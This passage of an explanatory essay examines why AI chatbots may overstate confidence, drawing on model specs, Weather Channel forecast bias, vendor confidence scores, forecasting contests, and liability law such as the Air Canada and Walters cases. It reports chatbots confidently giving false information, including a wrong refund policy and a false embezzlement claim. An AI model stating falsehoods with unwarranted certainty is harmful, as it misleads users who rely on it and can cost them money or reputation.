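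Later versions of the Spec had more specific rules for some risky subjects. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 version, a user gets dizzy after standing up quickly and asks what is wrong. The acceptable answer gives a drop in blood pressure as the typical explanation, lists other possible causes, and says when to see a doctor. The unacceptable answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension," which may well be correct but is more certain than the evidence justifies.

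OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. These two changes could conflict over hedges, because someone who likes short, direct answers may see "probably" as clutter, even though removing it changes the claim.

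The strength of a rule also matters. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made expressing uncertainty only a guideline and ranked the rules against lying and sycophancy higher. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that guidelines in the new version are still weak defaults, which context can override without an explicit instruction. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice.

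OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests, overall compliance for later GPT-5 models was in the mid-to-high 80s, with improvements in honesty and transparency. Because the overall score combines many rules, it doesn't measure how often a model fails to express doubt. *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the Spec also contains commitments about how OpenAI intends to train its models. Outsiders can't verify those commitments by testing the product.

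Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes calibration as part of honesty. The company wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also counts needless caveats and vague, overcautious answers as failures. Claude Opus 5's tendency to answer more often when uncertain doesn't necessarily break the calibration rule, because Claude may give a doubtful answer with a suitable hedge.

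In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, which found that GPT-3 could learn to state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers. Calibration remained moderately good when the questions differed from those in training. OpenAI therefore can't have overlooked the idea, but a result from one older model doesn't show that the method would have worked in open conversation.

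Some companies that sell to businesses treat expressed doubt mainly as a defect. Splunk's *Reducing hesitation and uncertainty*, a guide for customers who monitor AI agents, gives the example of a model that says it is hard to know whether people cause climate change. That doubt is unwarranted, so removing it would improve calibration. But one of the causes Splunk lists is too much randomness in choosing words, and reducing randomness would also make a model more consistent when it is wrong. A customer who reduced it without checking accuracy could turn justified doubt into overconfidence.

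### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Commercial pressure on stated confidence is easier to see in weather forecasting, where forecasters publish a probability of rain and everyone learns within a day whether it rained. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared the company's forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States over 14 months, from November 2004 to January 2006.

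The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30%. Overall, the company's probabilities were too high, especially from April to September. Its forecasts for more than six days ahead were also poorly calibrated, and in these it avoided giving a 50% chance. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time.

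The company's staff acknowledged to Silver that they had a commercial reason for overstating small chances of rain. People blame the forecaster if they get wet after a forecast of dry weather, but they hardly mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so overstating the chance of rain prevented complaints. Silver also reported that the company had long avoided forecasts of exactly 50% because they might seem indecisive, and had rounded them to 40% or 60% instead.

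A single forecast could not have exposed this bias, because a dry day is the more likely outcome whether the chance of rain is 20% or 5%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for claims of 99% confidence, about 42 forecasts of 20% are enough to distinguish a true rate of 5% from the stated 20%. The exaggeration also worsens the Brier score. When the true rate is 5%, a 5% forecast has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and stating 20% instead adds 0.15² = 0.0225, an increase of almost half.

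Researchers could do this without the company's cooperation because both the forecasts and the weather records were public. They could also compare the company's forecasts with noncommercial ones from the US National Weather Service, which Silver found well calibrated. Chatbot companies rarely face such a test because their products seldom state probabilities and most conversations are private.

The Weather Channel overstated a risk, while chatbots are usually criticized for understating their chance of being wrong. The same incentive could produce both faults. The Weather Channel shaded its forecasts to avoid the mistake that viewers noticed and resented. Chatbot users notice "I don't know" immediately but may never discover a wrong answer, so a company trying to avoid complaints would prefer the wrong answer. The practice of avoiding 50% forecasts is a closer parallel, since there a company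 removed an honest statement of doubt because of how it sounded.

The evidence of the company's motive comes from Silver's interviews. Bickel and Kim established the bias through measurement and traced the errors at the extremes to the company's forecasting procedure, but the data alone couldn't have shown why the company used that procedure.

### Products for buyers who can check

Some vendors sell confidence scores as a feature. Amazon's Textract, which reads text and numbers from scanned documents, attaches a score to each item it extracts. Amazon advises customers to set a minimum score when errors matter. Customers can then have a person check any item that scores below it.

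These customers have good reason to want calibrated scores. Suppose a company uses software to read invoices, an undetected error costs it $20, and a human check costs 50 cents. It should check an invoice when the chance of error is above 0.50/20, or 2.5%. If the software gives 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, the company skips the check and loses an average of $1 per invoice, twice the cost of checking. The company can discover this by having someone recheck a few hundred invoices, and then change its threshold or supplier.

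A vendor can sell confidence scores without promising that they are calibrated. Google's speech-recognition service can return a confidence estimate between 0 and 1 with a transcript, but Google warns in its documentation that the value is "not guaranteed to be accurate". A customer can still use the scores to decide which passages to check first, as long as errors tend to get lower scores. To use them as probabilities, the customer has to compare them with corrected transcripts. Customers who buy these scores mostly want to use them to direct human labor, so their demand doesn't show that consumers would choose a chatbot that displayed confidence scores.

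Forecasting contests penalize false certainty more directly. Metaculus, whose 2026 contests included both AI systems and people, asks entrants for the probabilities of future events. It uses a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to what happened. An entrant who is 90% sure and says so has an expected score of $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1=-0.33$. Claiming 99% lowers this to $0.9\ln 0.99+0.1\ln 0.01=-0.47$.

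Forecasting contests can reward overconfidence if only first place matters. An entrant that gives extreme probabilities will usually do worse than an honest rival, but will beat everyone with a lucky run of outcomes. Asking more questions reduces this problem because luck tends to even out. Contests also require entrants to give a probability, so a good result doesn't show how confident the same model would sound in an ordinary conversation.

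Companies that sell general chatbots also compete on error rates. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised that the model's answers, with web search, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It evidently expected some customers to care. But the figure doesn't measure whether the model sounded less certain when it was wrong.

### Liability and disclosure law

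Courts can make a company pay for a confident error, but the amounts have often been small. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

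Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but this didn't excuse the false statement, because the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. The exchange predates ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have used older technology, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works.

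A general warning helped OpenAI win another case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Rulings like this give companies a reason to display a standing disclaimer, which is easy to add, but less reason to put warnings on the particular answers that need them.

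The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI systems. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. It could therefore help people injured by dangerous medical advice, but not most people who lose money because of a wrong answer.

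The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

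The EU AI Act generally doesn't treat an ordinary chatbot as a high-risk system, so its provider won't have to publish an accuracy figure. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, but the Act doesn't specifically require calibration results. Even for a high-risk system, a provider could report 90% accuracy without reporting how sure the system sounds when it is wrong.
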